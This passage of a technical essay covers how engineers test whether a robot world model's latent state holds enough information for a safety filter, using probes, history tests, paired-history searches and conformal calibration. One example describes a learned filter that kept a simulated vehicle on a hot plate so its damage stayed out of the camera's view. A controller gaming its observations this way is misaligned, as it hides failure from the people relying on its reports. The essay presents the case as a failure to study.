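| Forecast probe: average squared error for a tilt | 0.148 | 0.248 |
| History test: reduction in that error | 0 | 0.073 |
| Pair search: spill risk after "heavy" and after "light" | 0.72 and 0.18, but only if somebody tilts a heavy bottle | 0.72 and 0.18 |

Judged by the forecast probe alone, the latent state looks better on the operator's recordings, where it is just as insufficient.

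### Probing for the present value

For a present-value probe, the engineer freezes the encoder, trains a small classifier on some recordings and scores it on others. A high score means the predicate can be decoded from the latent state in situations like the recorded ones. A low score can mean that the sensors didn't capture the information, that the encoder dropped it, or that the probe is too simple to decode it.

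When violations are rare, plain accuracy flatters a probe that always outputs "safe". Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe cases, gives this probe only 0.5. Kim and colleagues also estimate how much of the uncertainty about the label $Y$ an observation $X$ removes:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once $X$ is known. The probe's prediction loss gives an estimate of $H(Y \mid X)$ that on average can't be lower than the true value, so a weak probe makes the observation look less informative than it is.

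A test of these measures used a simulated vehicle that heats up on a hot plate and cools down elsewhere. The vehicle is unsafe above a certain temperature. An infrared camera always shows its heat, but an ordinary camera doesn't show that the vehicle has burned until it leaves the plate.

| Score for the present label | Ordinary camera | Infrared camera |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.864 | 0.982 |
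| Balanced accuracy | 0.738 | 0.966 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.182 | 0.909 |

An accuracy of 0.864 was not enough to keep the vehicle safe. When the vehicle started on the plate, still cool and at rest, the filter trained on the ordinary camera kept it there until it burned. Driving off would have made the damage visible, so the filter had learned to keep the failure out of view instead of preventing it. A filter using both cameras accelerated the vehicle off the plate in time.

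In the rice experiment, this test gives no warning. The camera embedding, the image encoder's output, reveals a current spill with a balanced accuracy of 0.988.

### Probing for later values

A forecast probe takes the latent state and a list of actions and predicts the predicate's later values. The engineer can train it directly on recorded outcomes, or she can roll the world model's own dynamics forward and classify the result. The rollout tests the latent state, the dynamics and the classifier together, so a good score means that all three worked on the recorded action sequences, but a bad score doesn't show which of them failed. A bad score may also mean that the outcome was unpredictable from the sensors.

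The probe's label should be the whole pattern of future values, or at least whether any violation occurs. Scoring the probe separately at each step would not reveal the problem with a latent state that merges the stuck and the alternating thermostat.

Kim and colleagues compared 16-step rollouts from two models of rice pouring. One used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor that helps show whether the bottle contains rice.

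| Share of all rollouts | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, predicted safe | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Spill, predicted safe | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Safe, predicted spill | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Spill, predicted spill | 0.232 | 0.233 |
| F1 score | 0.988 | 0.991 |

An F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. The scores in the table treat "safe" as the positive case, which makes missed spills less noticeable because three quarters of the rollouts are safe. But the two columns would look almost the same under any scoring rule, so touch adds almost nothing by these totals.

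The team then looked only at rollouts where the models disagreed. The camera-only model was right in 25 per cent of these and the touch model in 75 per cent. The camera-only model missed a spill in 39 per cent and raised a false alarm in 36 per cent. The published shares imply that the models disagreed on fewer than 1 rollout in 100, so this large difference had little effect on the overall figures.

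The likely reason is that most rollouts are easy to predict. If the bottle stays upright or the rice is already on the table, the bottle's contents don't affect the answer. They matter just before the first grains come out. Those moments are a small part of the recordings, but they are the main reason for having a filter. Scoring them separately would have exposed the gap.

In a further trial, the robot tilted a filled bottle 50 times, and the team recorded the failure probability that each model assigned to the chunk of actions that caused the spill. The camera-only model assigned more than half of these chunks a failure probability below 0.2.

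### Missing information or poor calibration

Not knowing whether the bottle is filled doesn't easily explain forecasts that low. If half of the bottles are filled and tilting a filled one always spills it, the best forecast of a spill from the camera alone is 0.5 for any tilted bottle. The missing information explains why the forecasts don't approach 1 for filled bottles and 0 for empty ones, but not why they would be 0.1 for both.

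Some of the gap could be legitimate. A chunk lasts about one second, and the model may have been unsure whether the tilt would go far enough in that time. The 50 cases also include only spills, and even a perfectly calibrated model gives some spills a low probability. If it correctly assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of 1,000 chunks, about 100 of them will include a spill. Settling the question would require grouping all chunks, including harmless ones, by their forecast and counting the spills in each group.

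Still, poor calibration probably contributed to the low forecasts. Kim and colleagues describe the camera-only predictions as miscalibrated, and they did not adjust the rice classifier's output probabilities after training. The touch model also assigned probabilities below 0.24 to some spills, although it had much better evidence about the bottles' contents. Recalibration could raise the average camera-only forecast to a sensible level, but it couldn't distinguish filled bottles from empty ones.

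### Adding the history back

The history test separates what the encoder dropped from what nobody could have known. The engineer trains two predictors of future violations. One receives the latent state $z_t$ and the actions $a$, and the other also receives the history $h_t$. The history gain is the difference between their errors on new recordings:

$$G = \text{error}(z_t, a) - \text{error}(z_t, h_t, a).$$

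A gain reliably above zero is evidence that the latent state lacks something the history contains. A gain of zero shows only that the history did not help these predictors on these data, for reasons Huang (2026) explains in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*.

A positive gain can also be misleading. If the predictor without history is too simple to extract the information in the latent state, past observations may improve its predictions by presenting the same information in an easier form. Huang therefore recommends predictors that are flexible, well trained and matched in capacity.

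To detect information that the encoder lost, the test must add earlier raw observations. Huang's version adds earlier latent states instead. In the bottle example, those states are all "not spilled", so adding them can't recover a scale reading that the encoder discarded.

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) shows that such a test can be unreliable when its data come from a random policy. The score compares predictions from the current observation and action with predictions that also use the two previous steps. It ranges from 0, when history gives no benefit, to 1. In a version of CartPole that hid both velocities, the score was 0.421 under a trained policy but 0.002 under a random one. Testing only with random actions would have suggested that the positions were enough, yet a policy that saw only positions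 earned a reward of 43, compared with 500 for one that also saw the two previous observations.

Mysore also added noise that carries over from one step to the next. The greater the carry-over, the more useful past observations become. Across 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, the score rose with the carry-over in seven, fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one. Mysore's explanation is that the scoring method first fits a flexible model to the current observation, then checks for the effect of history only in the remaining errors. In simple tasks, that model had already absorbed the noise pattern. Under random policies, the score stayed near zero despite the same noise. This looks more like a missed detection, because history was informative there too, although Mysore counts it as a sign that the test doesn't raise false alarms.

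In *PSM-WM*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a history test directly on latent states. Their model compresses the words, voices and video of a conversation and predicts labels for what comes next. They froze the states from several models and trained identical probes on each, with and without the original history as an added input. Scores are weighted F1, in per cent.

| Source of the state | State alone | State and history | History gain |
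|---|---|---|---|
| MISA, trained on present labels | 65.12 | 67.47 | 2.35 |
| BYOL, a representation learner | 67.12 | 68.86 | 1.74 |
| RSSM, a recurrent world model | 69.21 | 70.43 | 1.22 |
| ModularAgent, a world model | 69.62 | 70.28 | 0.66 |
| PSM-WM | 69.97 | 70.58 | 0.61 |

Adding history improved the probes' predictions in every row, so by this test no state was fully sufficient. PSM-WM came closest, but its lead of 0.05 points over ModularAgent is too small to mean much without a measure of spread.

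The third column also suggests that the reported gains are too low. Each state comes from the history, so an ideal probe given the history would score the same whichever state it also received. The five scores instead range from 67.47 to 70.58. The PSM-WM state alone scores 69.97 using information from the same conversations, so the history supports a score at least 4.85 points above that of the MISA state, about twice the reported gain. Probes that can't fully use the history make every state look more sufficient than it is.

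Meng and colleagues describe their results as "empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee" and leave predictions conditioned on actions to future work. Those predictions matter most for a safety filter, because the history gain can be zero on passive recordings but large after a new action.

### Searching for two histories with one latent state

*Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) states the principle behind a pair search as a theorem. It adds that changing the state's coordinates doesn't help, because the state still can't separate the two histories.

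In a random world, a different outcome isn't enough, because two identical bottles can also end differently. The engineer has to compare probabilities:

1. Encode many histories and find pairs with matching latent states but different pasts.
2. Recreate both situations, either in a simulator or on the robot.
3. Apply the same actions after each history, many times.
4. Compare how often violations occur.

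With 20 tilts after each scale reading, she would expect about 14 spills after "heavy" and four after "light", a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Rare violations require many more runs, about 23,000 after each history to distinguish a risk of 0.002 from one of 0.001 by the usual statistical standards.

A clear difference refutes sufficiency only if the latent states really match. Trained latent states contain hundreds of continuous numbers and almost never coincide exactly, and even a tiny difference may be readable. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of history apart from their latent states can check this. If it succeeds, the encoder has kept the distinction. It is often better to design the pairs than to wait for them to occur. Mootz and colleagues did this with maze scenes that differed only in the position of a block.

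Meng and colleagues used a less strict version of this test. They paired moments of conversation that had the same present label, then compared the latent states in pairs whose future labels matched with those in pairs whose future labels differed. In PSM-WM, the average similarity (where 1 means that two states point in the same direction) was 0.862 for pairs with the same future and 0.511 for pairs with different futures, a gap of 0.351. For states trained only on the present, the gap was 0.034. This is encouraging, but similarity doesn't show whether a predictor can use the difference, and two conversations can have different futures by chance.

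Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) described an influential earlier version for sequences of symbols in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, where the true state is the current intersection and the destination. In their *distinction* test, two routes lead to different states, and the model should allow continuations after one that it rules out after the other. In their *compression* test, two routes lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both.

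| Routes used in training | Probe for the intersection | Distinction: differences found | Compression: precision | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time without detours. A detour forces the driver to take a turn that the model didn't choose, much as a safety filter must handle actions missing from its recordings. When detours were added, the models trained on shortest routes failed almost completely.

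Only the distinction test bears directly on whether the latent state is missing information. A model that fails the compression test makes needless distinctions and gets at least one of its two answers wrong, but its latent state may still contain everything it needs. Even failing the distinction test leaves some doubt about whether information is missing, because both tests examine the model's outputs rather than the state itself. The probe located the intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases, so much of the failure may come from how the models used their states.

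In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what models carry over to new tasks. They gave each true state a random label of 0 or 1, retrained the model on a small sample of these labels and checked its answers on other inputs. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. When retrained to reconstruct the board, they often made errors that left the legal next moves unchanged. A state that captures only the legal next moves is enough to predict whether the next move is legal, but two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones a few turns later.

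The follow-up also explains why a linear probe is a poor way to evaluate such models. If a probe can decode several quantities from a latent state, it can't show which of them the model uses. The probe's score can also depend on how the researcher codes the board, for example by colour or by whose turn it is.

These sequence tests assume a world without chance or hidden variables. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) extends the idea to partially observed systems with actions. It treats two histories as equivalent if no controller with limited memory could tell them apart within a fixed number of steps. Merging equivalent histories preserves the probabilities of all observations under those controllers. If the safety predicate is among the observations, the engineer has a precise, finite target for her search.

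### Why data can refute sufficiency but not prove it

Two histories with the same latent state but different risks are enough to refute sufficiency, but no finite number of pairs with matching risks can prove it without further assumptions. For example, if the longest test run has 100 steps, the data can't rule out a failure at step 101 that occurs after one history but not after another with the same latent state.

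Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example in their 2024 study. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A model that always predicts that every column is a legal move is right in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are rarely full. Tests of the next move, or the next ten, would almost never reveal that the model has no information about the board.

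Even over short horizons, there can be too many action sequences to test. Trying each of the bottle's 59,049 ten-step sequences 100 times after each of two histories would take almost 12 million runs. An untried action can have any effect, and a finite number of trials can always miss a small enough difference in risk.

The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that testing the Markov property means testing many conditional independence statements, one for each gap in time, and that these are much harder to test when the conditioning variables are continuous. With continuous latent states, the test has to pool similar states and assume that they behave alike.

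Under some assumptions, a finite number of tests can prove that a latent state is sufficient. For the vehicle near an edge, if the engineer knows that there are only 13 states and that nothing happens by chance, she can try every sequence of three actions from every state. These tests cover every difference that partition refinement found. For a robot in a kitchen, she has no such list, so the test report should state the range it covered, such as "no difference in risk above 0.05 for these 40 actions over ten steps".

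### Training on a sensor the robot won't have

When a latent state fails these tests, a better sensor can help, even if the robot has it only during training. For example, infrared targets during training helped the wax model that takes only camera images as input. Kim and colleagues compared this model's filter with the filters of two other models, one trained only on ordinary images and one that received both ordinary and infrared images.

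In each of 20 trials per model, the robot held the pan over the hotplate until the filter intervened. The last column gives the average brightness of the infrared image at that moment, with its standard deviation. A brighter image means a higher temperature.

| Input and training target | Rollout F1 | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.899 | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
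| Camera input, infrared also a target | 0.943 | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |
| Camera and infrared input | 0.986 | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

The samples are small, but the confidence intervals for the lift rates, 4 to 39 per cent and 80 to 100 per cent, are far apart. The team used the best-performing checkpoint of each model, which may overstate how well all three perform.

A present-value probe would have given an engineer no reason to prefer the model with infrared targets, because that model's encoded image removed only 0.15 of the uncertainty about present overheating, about the same as the camera-only model's. The rollout score correctly showed that the model with infrared targets was better.

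The two results are compatible because a model can learn that lifting the pan prevents overheating without learning to estimate the wax's temperature. The brightness figures fit this explanation. The filter with infrared input consistently intervened only when the wax was nearly too hot. The filter with infrared targets intervened earlier and at widely varying temperatures, so it had learned how to intervene without learning when intervention was needed.

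Another possible explanation is that training on infrared images taught the recurrent part of the model to track how long the pan had been on the hotplate. The probe would have missed this because it read the output of the image encoder, before the recurrent part added its memory. A present-value probe and a history test on the full recurrent state would help show whether this happened.

### What calibrating the threshold buys

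In the rice task, Kim and colleagues kept the latent state unchanged and adjusted the filter's threshold by conformal calibration, the method that Mootz and colleagues used in their maze. The calibration set was the 50 chunks that had caused spills. For a target of letting through at most 12 per cent of such chunks, the threshold is the sixth-lowest failure probability predicted for the 50. If a new spill-causing chunk is like those 50, the chance that its predicted failure probability falls below the threshold is at most $6/51$, or about 0.118.

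The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the touch model, so the camera-only filter had to stop the robot at a predicted risk of 2 per cent. The team then ran each filter 50 times with a filled bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Runs in which the robot poured | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filled bottle, so rice spilled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle, so no harm done | 18% | 60% |

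Both filters came close to the 12 per cent target, and with 50 runs the difference is well within chance. But the camera-only filter blocked 82 per cent of the harmless pours, compared with 40 per cent for the filter with touch.

Calibration would limit the rate of missed spills even if the model produced random numbers, but the filter would then let through harmless and harmful pours equally often. The camera-only filter came close to this, letting through 18 per cent of harmless pours and 14 per cent of harmful ones, which is good evidence that its forecasts contained little information about the contents.

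The guarantee is also narrower than an operator might think, because it limits the share of spill-causing chunks that get through, not the share of permitted pours that spill. If filled and empty bottles are equally common, 44 per cent of the pours that the camera-only filter permits end in a spill (7 in 16), compared with 19 per cent for the filter with touch (7 in 37).

Stricter targets require more recorded accidents for calibration. With 50 recorded spills, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, unless it refuses every pour. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would require at least 999 spills. Collecting that many accidents is feasible when they are rice spills, but not when they are injuries. Changing the bottle or the pouring policy also requires a new calibration set.
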